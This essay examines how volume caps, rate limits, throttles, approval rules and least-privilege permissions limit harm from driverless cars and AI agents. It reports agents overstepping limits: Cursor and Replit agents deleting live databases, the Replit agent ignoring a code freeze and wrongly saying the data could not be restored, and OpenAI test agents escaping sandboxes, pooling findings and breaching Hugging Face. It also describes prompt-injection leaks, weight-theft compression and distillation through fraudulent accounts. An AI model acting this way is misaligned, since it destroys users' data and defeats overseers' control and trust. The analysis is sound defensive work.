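In 2023, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) limited the number of cars that Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary with driverless taxis in San Francisco, could run. The DMV was already investigating Cruise's AI system. On the night of 17 August, a Cruise taxi entered an intersection on a green light and collided with a fire truck on its way to a call. Hull (2023) reported that the taxi's passenger was injured. The DMV asked Cruise to halve its fleet, and the company agreed to run no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night, according to KQED's *Cruise Robotaxi Fleet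 Will Be Halved After 2 Crashes in San Francisco*. The limit was to last until the investigation was complete and Cruise had taken "appropriate corrective actions", according to the DMV's statement in Fox Business' *California DMV requests Cruise to halve driverless car fleet after collision*.

About six weeks later, on the evening of 2 October, a human-driven car hit a woman on a San Francisco crossing and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi. The taxi braked hard but ran over her and stopped. It then drove on with her underneath. According to the California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), it travelled about 20 feet and reached 7 miles per hour before stopping again.

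Cruise explained that the taxi moved because its software classified a frontal impact as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over out of traffic when it should have made an emergency stop. The software also did not detect that the taxi was already in the outermost lane. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) dates the first affected software to October 2021 and covers all 950 copies of the driverless system. The company estimated that a collision of this kind, with a risk of serious injury, could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles.

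If each car drove as far as before, halving the fleet halved the daily miles. That made such an accident about half as likely on any given night, but it did not change the risk per mile. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, whose investigation Cruise (2024) filed with a state regulator, noted that this was the first injury to a pedestrian involving a Cruise car in over five million miles of driving. If the fault had been present throughout, Cruise's own estimate implies only a 5% to 39% chance of an accident like this within that distance, so a record that long would not have shown that the cars were safe. A Cruise spokesperson told KQED that the accident was an "extremely rare event", which was true of any one mile or night.

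The smaller fleet also did not bring a repair closer. The August investigation concerned collisions such as the one with the fire truck, and the October fault was different. Nobody knew to look for it until 2 October. Six weeks would otherwise have been long enough to find it, since Cruise needed about three weeks after the accident to search its past driving data, run simulations and estimate how often the problem might recur. If only an accident would reveal the fault, Cruise would have had that first accident with a fleet of any size, and the cap could only affect when it happened.

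The cap met some of the five conditions. The number of accidents depended on the number of cars on the road, which regulators could count fairly easily. But the severity of each accident did not depend on the size of the fleet, and the reaction was far too slow for this kind of harm. A car travelling at 7 miles per hour covers 20 feet in about two seconds, and starting from rest probably added only a few seconds. According to notes of a later meeting, given in Quinn Emanuel's report, a remote assistant was connected to the taxi but gave no input until after its final stop.

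The cap might also have ended before the danger did. The DMV had tied it to the August investigation, and Cruise could have satisfied that investigation with the October fault still in every car. Cruise was already asking to expand. Quinn Emanuel found that the DMV's director had arranged to visit the company on 3 October, the morning after the accident, to discuss a larger fleet in San Francisco.

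The smaller fleet did have one lasting benefit, which follows from the reaction-time formula. After the first accident, Cruise's other cars still had the same fault. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the accident, and Cruise paused its driverless fleet everywhere on 26 October. With half as many cars in San Francisco, the fleet drove fewer miles in which the fault could injure a second person. If, for illustration, the cars drove 500,000 miles between the accident and the suspension, the chance of a second such accident would have been between about 0.5% and 5%, and twice as many cars would have roughly doubled it. So the cap probably prevented a small amount of harm, though far less than halving the fleet might suggest.

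Poor communication slowed the reaction. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October, but nobody from Cruise mentioned it to the California DMV. The DMV maintained that the video it saw that day ended at the taxi's first stop. Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had probably played, or tried to play, the full video, and that a bad internet connection may have hidden the end. The DMV learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October. Its order cited both the car's behaviour and Cruise's failure to disclose it.

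A limit on the car's movements would have suited this danger better than a limit on the number of cars. Cruise could have required any taxi that had hit something to stay still until a person had checked around it. This would have prevented dragging accidents, however many cars were running. But a stationary car can block traffic or an ambulance, and Cruise had designed its cars to pull over partly to avoid that sort of problem. The company's eventual software update would have kept the taxi still in the circumstances of 2 October.

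The DMV's suspension also limited the number of driverless cars, but it set the limit at zero, so it prevented the harm in California for as long as it lasted. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) gave no end date and made the return of the permits depend on Cruise meeting the department's requirements, which included an analysis of the cause and evidence that Cruise had tested its changes. Cruise could still test its cars with a safety driver at the wheel.

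Cruise's robotaxi service did not recover. In December 2024, GM (2024) announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work and combine the two companies' engineers to develop driver assistance for personal cars. GM gave commercial reasons: the time and money needed to expand the business and an increasingly competitive market.

California has since let its regulator impose more kinds of limits. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes rules that allow the department to restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speed and operation in bad weather. Unlike a smaller fleet, a speed limit can make each collision less severe, but no practical speed limit would have stopped a taxi from dragging someone at 7 miles per hour. The rules also require a safety case and, for cars, 50,000 miles of testing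 at each phase before commercial use. A fault that causes one accident in 10 million miles has about a 0.5% chance of causing an accident during 50,000 miles of testing.

### The value of time without a plan

Defenders of deferral can reply that extra time is valuable even when nobody has decided how to use it. Economists call this *option value*, the value of being able to choose later, when more is known. A company whose accounts are intact can still repair its agent, replace it or switch it off, but it loses those choices once the agent deletes the accounts. On this view, demanding a plan for the delay is a mistake, because the most useful discovery may be one that nobody expected.

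The invoice agent shows how strong this reply can be. Suppose the company has no repair programme, but each day there is a 1% chance that someone else publishes a fix it can install. At 1,000 payments a day, the agent has about a 10% chance of a serious error each day, so the chance that an error comes before the fix is about 10 ÷ (10 + 1), or 91%. At 50 payments a day, the daily chance of an error is about 0.5%, and the chance that it comes before the fix falls to 0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 1), or 33%. The cap therefore prevents a good deal of harm even though the company has no plan to repair the agent.

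This works because the fix arrives at the same pace however slowly the agent runs. But if people can discover the fault only by watching the agent make payments, the cap slows discovery too. The daily chance of a fix falls from 1% to 0.05%, and the error again comes first 91% of the time. The value of waiting therefore depends on where improvement comes from. Research in other laboratories, better defences at banks and new laws can all arrive while the agent is idle, but most lessons from the agent's own use require it to be running.

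Risks can also grow over time. Attackers may find new methods, employees may give the agent wider permissions, and a competitor may release something more dangerous. Meanwhile, a capped system does less of the good it was built to do. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* summarises a paper in which Nick Bostrom weighs the drawbacks of delay for artificial general intelligence from the standpoint of people alive today. He finds that it is often best to reach the capability fairly quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because developers can make rapid safety gains by studying the actual system. Very long delays are rarely best in his analysis, unless the initial risk is extremely high and safety improves at just the right pace.

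The reply shows that deferral can be better than immediate, unrestricted release. It is a weaker argument for releasing a system that would otherwise stay unreleased, because a developer that waits keeps the same options and risks no accidents from the system's use in the meantime. To justify releasing the system under a cap, the developer needs some reason to expect a fix before the accident, and a rough idea of how likely that is. Cruise had six weeks with a smaller fleet, during which its engineers could have repaired the fault if anyone had found it.

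## Limits on volume and speed

Cruise's smaller fleet limited volume but prevented little harm, because a single car could do all the damage. Some other volume limits prevent nearly all of the harm they are aimed at. How much harm a limit prevents usually depends on what it counts and on whether people can do the same thing where the limit does not apply.

### How a rate limiter works

Many online services limit volume with a *token bucket*. The tokens here are permits, and have nothing to do with the fragments of text, also called tokens, that language models read and write. Each customer has a bucket that holds up to B permits and refills at r permits a minute. A request uses up one permit, and when the bucket is empty the service refuses the request or makes it wait. In t minutes, a customer who starts with a full bucket can therefore make at most

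B + r × t

requests. With a bucket of 50 and a refill of one permit a minute, a customer can send 50 requests at once, 110 in the first hour and 1,490 in the first day.

Ma and Forzani (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, contrast the token bucket with a "leaky bucket", which enforces a constant rate and discards any requests above it. A token bucket suits customers better because they tend to work in bursts, but it can also allow harmful bursts. If an attack needs 40 requests in quick succession, the developer has to shrink the bucket, because slowing the refill will not stop the attack.

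A permit can stand for one request, a certain amount of text, a dollar or a gigabyte. Counting requests is simple, but one request may be for a single word and another for a whole program. Counting text tracks the model's work more closely. A spending limit caps financial losses directly. If a company's bank releases at most $10,000 a day to an invoice-paying agent, the agent cannot lose more than that in a day, however many wrong payments it makes.

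### Ten guesses at a PIN

A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values. If the owner picked it at random, a thief who gets ten tries has a 0.1% chance of guessing it, while a thief with unlimited tries is certain to succeed. The PIN is a weak secret, so almost all of its protection comes from the throttle on tries.

The limit has to be final, however. If the phone allows ten new tries every day, a thief can try all 10,000 PINs in 1,000 days and will find the right one in about 500 days on average. The limit also has to cover every place where the thief can guess. If the thief can copy the phone's contents to another computer and try PINs there, the limit on the phone gives no protection.

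### Capping the data that leaves a network

A cap on outgoing data can protect a model's weights because the file is so large. If the weights take up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) and only 10 gigabytes may leave the data centre each day, even a thief who controls all the outgoing traffic needs 100 days to copy the model. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that from it, whatever their method.

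A daily cap only delays a theft, so it depends on somebody noticing the theft before it is complete. For example, if the company has a 1% chance of detecting the thief each day, the thief has a 37% chance of going unnoticed for 100 days. Compression may also shorten the delay. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, found that thieves could compress weights enough to finish in days a theft that would otherwise take months. If the thief compressed the 1-terabyte model to a sixteenth of its original size, the theft would take just over six days, and the chance of going unnoticed would rise to 94%.

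A cap on the total data sent out over the model's life would not depend on detection, provided the cap was smaller than the compressed model. But the cap would also have to leave room for customers' answers. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argues that this may be manageable, because text takes up little space and the total text a company's most powerful model generates may not be much larger than its weights.

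The same article proposes a way to shrink the answers further. An inner data centre runs the strong model, and an outer one runs a weaker model that the company could accept losing. The weaker model is trained to imitate the strong one, so it can predict much of each answer. The inner data centre sends only the information needed to correct those predictions, and the outer one reconstructs the full answer for the customer. The article describes a hundredfold reduction as plausible but very uncertain. It estimates a 25% chance, roughly, that the scheme would cheaply ensure that a thief had to defeat the building's physical security, and about a 60% chance that it would be useful even without that guarantee. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* suggests tighter limits for more capable models, with the strongest ones sending only very short answers to a weaker model that writes the full text.

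Even a perfect cap of this kind would not stop an intruder from using the model inside the data centre. Redwood Research thinks this would be considerably less bad than losing the weights but could still cause huge problems.

Anthropic introduced caps on outgoing data in May 2025, calling them "preliminary" and publishing no figure. Its security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. The company expects the caps eventually to be low enough that even a thief who had broken deep into its systems would find it very difficult to finish stealing model weights before someone noticed. To set the caps, staff had to find out what data was leaving and why, which also helped them detect and respond to other problems. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) recommends similar caps as a complement to checking the model's outputs, along with a rule that every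 message leaving the server must answer an incoming request.

### One user with thousands of accounts

Most limits on AI services apply to each account, and an organisation can open many accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers of copying its models' abilities on a large scale through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Developers often distil their own models to make cheaper versions, but Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from distilling Claude, and the company does not sell access to Claude in China.

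By Anthropic's count, the three developers had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot AI for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Many of the accounts came from commercial resellers, who replaced each banned account with a new one. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers.

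The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. Spread over 100 days, for illustration, that is fewer than seven a day, and ordinary customers would not accept a cap that low. A cap would have hindered some of the copying more than this average suggests, because Moonshot used hundreds of accounts, which must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each. But halving the cap only doubles the number of accounts a copier needs, which matters only if accounts are expensive or difficult to open.

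Anthropic found the campaigns through patterns visible only across accounts, such as near-identical prompts, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. It caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic has since built more tools for spotting coordinated accounts and tightened its checks on the kinds of customer the copiers most often impersonated. If the company can tell that 1,000 accounts belong to one customer, it can apply one limit to their combined use.

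### More requests, rarer failures

Even if nobody evades a cap, raising it lets the model receive more requests, which makes rare failures more likely. Jones and colleagues' forecasting method could help a developer estimate how likely those failures would be under a higher cap.

The method converts each test query's elicitation probability p, its chance of drawing out the unwanted behaviour, into a score, −log(−log p), which rises with p. Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score tends to fall in a straight line as the score increases. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with rare maximums, predicts this pattern under fairly general conditions. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to estimate the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

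Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million (10⁻⁶) chance of drawing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1-in-10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third. If the straight line continues, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold.

| Number of queries | Chance that the riskiest one draws a harmful answer |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
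| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 15 |

This model would reach the last row in ten days at 100,000 queries a day, but a cap of 1,000 a day would extend that to almost three years. Jones and colleagues suggest repeating the forecast while a model is in use, to estimate how much longer it can run at low risk. A developer could use the extra time to strengthen the model's safeguards before it reaches the dangerous rows.

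The forecasts are useful but rough. Across all the test sizes that Jones and colleagues tried for chemical and biological misuse, the estimate for the riskiest query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also forecast how Claude 3.5 Sonnet would answer multiple-choice questions on topics such as avoiding being switched off, when given up to 90,000 different sets of standing instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method.

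Jones and colleagues never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in queries, and they assumed that the kind of query would stay the same. That assumption is a serious weakness for staged deployment, because a higher cap can attract new uses, such as the agents in the hypothetical case from *Deployment Corrections*.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, measured the probability that a model's reply to a real user prompt marked as toxic would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that a small test may contain no examples of a rare and especially risky kind of prompt, so the line describes only the more common kinds.

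They propose training the model so that its worst failures are easier to forecast. In two artificial tests, a grid with hidden traps and a game in which a model had to keep a password secret, this training reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of 14 to 60. On the toxic prompts, the small model they trained typically showed about a threefold improvement. The largest gains came in settings much simpler than a public chatbot.

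Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of compute. This misses other ways of saying the same thing. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by sampling from a version of the model altered to give harmful answers more readily, then adjusting the results to estimate the original model's probability of giving a harmful answer. This needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling the original model directly.

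They also showed that a single try can miss harmful answers that repeated tries turn up. They put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta. When the model gave only its most probable answer, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

A limit on repeated tries can therefore protect a model the way it protects a PIN. If a request has a 1-in-10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, someone who may ask ten times has about a 0.1% chance of success. But this protection can fail if the person opens other accounts or rewords the request. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewording, with no attempt to trick the model, raised the chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B from about 1 in 8 million to 28% for one request about spreading xenophobia. A limit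 on identical requests would not cover rewordings, so the developer has to count attempts at the same goal, which is much harder to define.

### Throttles built into chips

Ma and Forzani propose putting the limit in the hardware that runs the model. They argue that an agent with broad permissions may be able to alter the software meant to restrain it, because both run on the same machine. The agent could not alter a limit built into circuits that no program can read or change. Such circuits would also let a company slow a suspicious model rather than leave it at full speed or shut down the whole chip.

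The proposal describes four ways to restrict how quickly a chip can fetch data from its own memory, none of which needs much new circuitry. The first shrinks the cache, a small, fast store that the processing cores share. The second delays each request to the cache, and the third uses a token bucket to space out the cache's replies. The fourth limits access to the memory inside each core.

Ma and Forzani tested these methods in a simulation of Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip, but have not built them into a real chip. They measured a language model's speed separately for reading the prompt and for writing the answer one token at a time. The table shows how much each stage slowed when they cut a resource to an eighth of its normal level or made the cache delay eight times as long.

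| What the throttle restricts | Speed lost reading the prompt | Speed lost writing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the shared cache | 80% | 3% |
| Delay in reaching the shared cache | 3% | 80% |
| Rate of replies from the shared cache | 66% | 19% |
| Access to memory inside each core | 63% | 17% |

No single method slows both stages severely, so a company would have to combine them. In the simulation, most of the other programs tested, such as scientific calculations, slowed far less than the language model. The method that was slowest to take full effect needed about 80,000 clock cycles. That is about 57 microseconds at the simulated chip's clock speed, although the paper gives it as roughly 50 milliseconds. Either delay is short enough for almost any purpose.

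With an 80% cut, the model needs five days to do one day's work. It can still finish the work, so the throttle prevents harm only if someone uses the extra time to investigate. Ma and Forzani leave detecting dangerous behaviour to other researchers, and assume that a trusted authority, or a future detector on the chip itself, will send the signal to slow down. They expect an operator who needs answers quickly to switch to a weaker model, which would reduce the danger. But an operator with spare chips could instead split the work among five throttled ones, so a limit on each chip has much the same weakness as a limit on each account.

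### Slowing an agent's actions

A developer can also slow an agent between actions. A delay holds each action for a fixed time before it takes effect, so someone can cancel it. A cool-down period pauses the agent after a certain number of actions or a warning sign. An approval rule makes the agent wait until a person agrees to the next step.

As the reaction-time formula suggests, how well these limits work depends on how quickly the people or systems watching notice a problem and respond. If an agent's payments wait ten minutes before going out and a clerk checks the queue once an hour, the clerk will see only about one payment in six in time to cancel it. If the payments wait an hour, the clerk will have a chance to see all of them.

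Some damage happens too quickly for anyone to interrupt. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that on 24 April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. The agent, Cursor running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, had been doing a routine task and had found an access key with wider permissions than the company realised. It destroyed the database and its backups with a single command in nine seconds. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the company's service was down for 30 hours.

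The company eventually recovered its data, according to The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database in 9 seconds"*. The Verge advised caution about the details because some came from the chatbot's own account of what it had done.

Limiting the agent to one command a minute would have made no difference, because it deleted the database with a single command. An attentive engineer could not have reacted within nine seconds either. A delay between the command and the erasure would have worked better. If the cloud provider had hidden the database at once but kept the data for two days, PocketOS could have reversed the deletion within minutes of noticing it.

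#### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

A limit on volume or speed can help a great deal when damage builds up over many actions. In late July 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital installed new software on all but one of its eight order-handling servers. When the software went into use on 1 August, one of its settings activated disused code on that server. The code kept sending orders to buy and sell shares without registering that earlier orders had gone through. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than four million trades while trying to fill 212 customer orders, and it lost more than $460 million.

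The loss averaged about $10 million a minute. If Knight had stopped the server within a minute, it could have absorbed the loss. Instead, its staff spent most of an hour looking for the cause while the trading continued. During that time they removed the new software from the seven servers that had been working properly, which spread the fault to those servers. Before the market opened, the firm's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but the emails were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them.

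The US Securities and Exchange Commission later found that Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares accumulated. The firm had not connected that limit to any automatic control that could stop the orders. An enforced limit could have halted trading within seconds, even if no one understood the fault.

#### Robots at walking pace

Industrial safety standards limit a machine's speed so that a person has time to react. Robots normally work behind fences, but a technician sometimes has to go inside to teach a robot a new movement. Under the international standard ISO 10218, the robot must then move no faster than 250 millimetres per second, roughly a fifth of walking pace. The technician also holds a switch that stops the robot if they let go or squeeze it hard in alarm.

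If the technician takes half a second to react, a robot moving at 0.25 metres per second travels 12.5 centimetres before the stop signal. At 2 metres per second, it would travel a full metre. The slower robot also hits less hard, because kinetic energy depends on the square of speed. At an eighth of the speed, it carries a sixty-fourth of the energy.

Under this rule, the technician stands beside the robot with a hand on the switch, and the lower speed makes each blow gentler. Developers who slow down AI agents often have neither safeguard. The person responsible for an agent may be in a meeting or asleep, and deleting a database does the same damage however slowly the agent works.

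### Approval before each step

Requiring a person to approve every step appears to solve the problem of reaction time, since the agent must wait for a response, but the check still depends on the person paying attention. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, required users to approve commands and file changes by default. The company's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue" among these users. After clicking "approve" many times, people stop looking closely at what they are approving.

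According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. Resilient Cyber reported an earlier figure of 93% from the company. A high approval rate does not prove inattention, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too.

In an Anthropic experiment, 1,053 paid testers worked on a coding task with an AI agent, and partway through, the researchers put a clearly dangerous command into one of the approval requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more approval requests.

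By this measure, approval prevented about one dangerous command in seven. The testers worked in an artificial environment and had nothing of their own to lose, so people may be more careful with their own work. The testers also knew they were being evaluated, though not for what, which may have made them more careful than usual. But the artificial setting alone doesn't easily explain the decline within sessions, because the setting didn't change. Anthropic ran the study in support of a product that replaces human approval, so independent evidence would be welcome.

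Many users also remove the limit themselves. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that approve some commands automatically, and most of those rules were broad enough to allow practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with approval turned off altogether. Developers therefore may not be able to count on customers to approve each step.

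In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for most individual and team subscribers. A classifier now checks each action in place of the user and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's systems. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the experiment, and its performance did not decline as sessions went on. In one case inside Anthropic, it stopped Claude from killing processes across about 2,000 computing units and deleting training jobs that were still running, which a person reviewing commands late in the day might well have approved.

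Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, versus 2.4% in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment's because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

The classifier still missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. In tests by Apollo Research, an AI safety company, it missed 7% of artificial attacks even after Anthropic had strengthened it. Anthropic therefore still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

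People seem to pay more attention to some requests than to others. Claude Code users reject 39% of the whole plans they are asked to approve, compared with 3% of requests for individual permissions. Some of those rejections must be about taste or efficiency rather than danger. Even so, a developer will probably get more protection by asking a person about a few important decisions each day than by asking about every command.

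## Read-only access and restricted tools

PocketOS would have kept its database if the access key its coding agent found had not allowed deletions. The delete command would have failed without anyone having to intervene within nine seconds.

Computer scientists have a rule for setting permissions, called *least privilege*. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". For example, an agent that answers suppliers' questions about unpaid invoices needs to read the invoice records, but not to see salaries, change bank details or browse the web.

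The rule is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary programs. A payroll program does the same things every month, so an administrator can list the permissions it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, so companies often give it broad access in case a task requires it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) describes a 2024 case in which an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes that left the machine unusable.

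Companies enforce least privilege on agents in several ways, and often combine them.

| Mechanism | What it does | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed-tool list | The software that runs the agent carries out calls to listed tools and refuses all others | A listed tool can do more than its name suggests |
| Separate credentials | The agent logs in with its own account, which has fewer rights than an employee's | The agent finds someone else's key |
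| Read-only database role | The database rejects commands to add, change or delete records | The role can still read records the task does not need |
| Sandbox | The agent's code runs on a virtual computer cut off from other systems | The sandbox, or a service it relies on, has a flaw |
| Network boundary | A firewall blocks traffic except to approved addresses | Somebody sets it up wrongly |

In each case, software outside the model enforces the limit. An instruction such as "do not change the database" is only part of the text the model reads, so it works only if the model follows it every time. In a safety case, an enforced limit supports a control-based claim, while an instruction supports only an intrinsic claim about how the model behaves. A developer can tell the two apart by asking what would happen if the model attempted the forbidden action.

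### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit. Replit lets people create software by describing what they want. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody changes the program, and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. According to his posts on X, the agent still deleted the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost 1,200 companies. The agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data, but he was able to.

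Software teams often enforce a code freeze by removing everyone's permission to publish changes. Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction in his conversation with the agent. The agent still had full rights over the database, which therefore carried out the agent's commands.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate each customer's live database from the one used in development. He also promised a planning mode in which the agent could discuss the code without changing it. Neither change makes the agent more likely to obey a freeze, but with the databases separated, an agent that ignores one should destroy only test data. The drawback is that developers have to take an extra step to move their changes into the live application.

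The agent's explanations of its actions are weak evidence about the cause because the same model generated them. Replit did not need to know the cause to choose an effective limit.

### Is reading harmless?

Read-only access would have protected Lemkin's database. It also seems a natural first stage for a system that a developer does not yet trust, because it prevents the system from changing anything directly. The system can still cause harm through its output.

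#### The system discloses what it reads

An assistant that can read a company's files may repeat their contents to the wrong person. If its account can open the payroll folder, an employee who asks what a project costs may learn what a colleague earns.

Outsiders can also cause leaks deliberately through *prompt injection*, planting instructions in text that a model will read, such as an email or a web page. In June 2025, the security company Aim Security disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that draws on a worker's emails and documents. An attacker could have extracted internal information by sending one email, without the recipient clicking on anything or Copilot changing any files. Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported that no customers had been affected.

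The programmer Simon Willison argued in a 2025 essay that the danger comes from combining three things: private data, text from strangers and a way to send information out. Removing any one of them closes this route but makes the assistant less useful. Without private data it cannot answer questions about the business, without text from strangers it cannot summarise incoming email, and without a way to send information out it cannot reply to a supplier or search the web. A less restrictive measure is to give the assistant only the permissions of the employee using it. This would protect the payroll folder from most employees, but an attacker could still reach whatever that employee can read.

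#### People carry out its advice

A system with no tools can still cause harm if somebody follows its advice. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thoresen and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who replaced the table salt in his diet with sodium bromide for three months after consulting ChatGPT. He developed paranoia and hallucinations and spent three weeks in hospital. The doctors did not have a record of his conversation, so they could not establish what ChatGPT had told him. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide and gave no specific health warning.

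Inside a company, a person who routinely accepts an agent's recommendations gives the agent much of the power that read-only access was meant to withhold. Suppose the invoice agent may only recommend payments, and a clerk makes them. Over 30,000 payments, the agent would recommend about three seriously wrong ones. In Anthropic's approval experiment, testers refused dangerous commands only 13.6% of the time. If clerks caught bad recommendations at the same rate, about 2.6 of the three would still be paid.

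The company could mostly block this route by requiring the clerk to check every payment against the original contract, but that might take as long as doing the job without the agent. If most of the risk comes from new suppliers and changed bank details, the company could require the check only for those and keep more of the agent's benefit.

#### Other software acts on its output

Suppose the agent writes a list of due invoices, and a payment program pays everything on the list each night. The agent decides which payments happen, even though it has no permission to make them. A developer who examines only the agent's permissions will miss this danger, because it depends on what the whole chain of software can do.

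The payment program can close the route by refusing any bank account that is not on a list staff maintain, and any amount that does not match an order. New suppliers would then have to wait for a person to add them. This kind of check works well when the output is narrow, such as a supplier number and an amount, but badly for program code, because if software runs whatever code an agent writes, the agent effectively has that software's permissions.

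### Putting rules between the model and its tools

Researchers often test permission controls on AgentDojo, a set of office tasks such as paying bills and sorting email, in which some of the text an agent reads contains planted instructions. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) used it to test *Progent*, a system that checks each tool call against written rules. A rule might allow the agent to send money only to certain recipients. Ordinary software does the checking, so the planted instructions cannot override the rules. With hand-written rules, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from about 41% to about 2%, and the agent did its ordinary tasks about as well as before.

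*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, describes a system that divides the work between two models. One receives only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. The other reads emails and documents and extracts facts from them, but cannot use any tools. Separate software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks a security rule before each tool call. For example, it can refuse to send a document to someone who does not already have access to it.

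This design completed 77% of the AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in place, compared with 84% for an undefended system. The loss is modest, and the guarantees do not depend on the model detecting an attack. But they cover only what the system does with data and tools. A malicious email can still cause the system to summarise it falsely, so the user may act on bad advice.

Both systems also need someone to write good rules, which is easier for a fixed set of office tasks than for an agent that might do anything. Both defend against text that misleads the model, but neither was tested to see whether a highly capable agent could find a flaw in the software that enforces the rules.

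### Agents that left their test environments

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents found such flaws. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking cybersecurity tests in sandboxes that were supposed to keep them off the internet and, in most cases, apart from each other. They exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. There they obtained credentials and a limited amount of private data. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. An internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release was responsible for most of this activity. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

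OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents found previously unknown flaws in a service that the sandbox relied on.

OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the main test, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other. Agents rarely gave up, even on tasks that appeared impossible, and some tried riskier methods the longer they worked. They could also share what they found, so a discovery by one agent helped the others. A limit on what each agent can do alone is much weaker if the agents can pool their efforts.

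OpenAI reacted slowly. An agent first gained unintended internet access on 26 May, and an internal team noticed some of this activity in late May. But the leaders who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know how significant the activity was. They had the affected service rebuilt and the tests restarted, and by 8 July agents were online and communicating again. A security alert on 19 July prompted OpenAI to start stopping the tests, 54 days after the first access and three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

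OpenAI had software that monitors models' written reasoning, but it was not running on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because the company improved its monitoring using what it learned from the incident. It now expects staff to pause an activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

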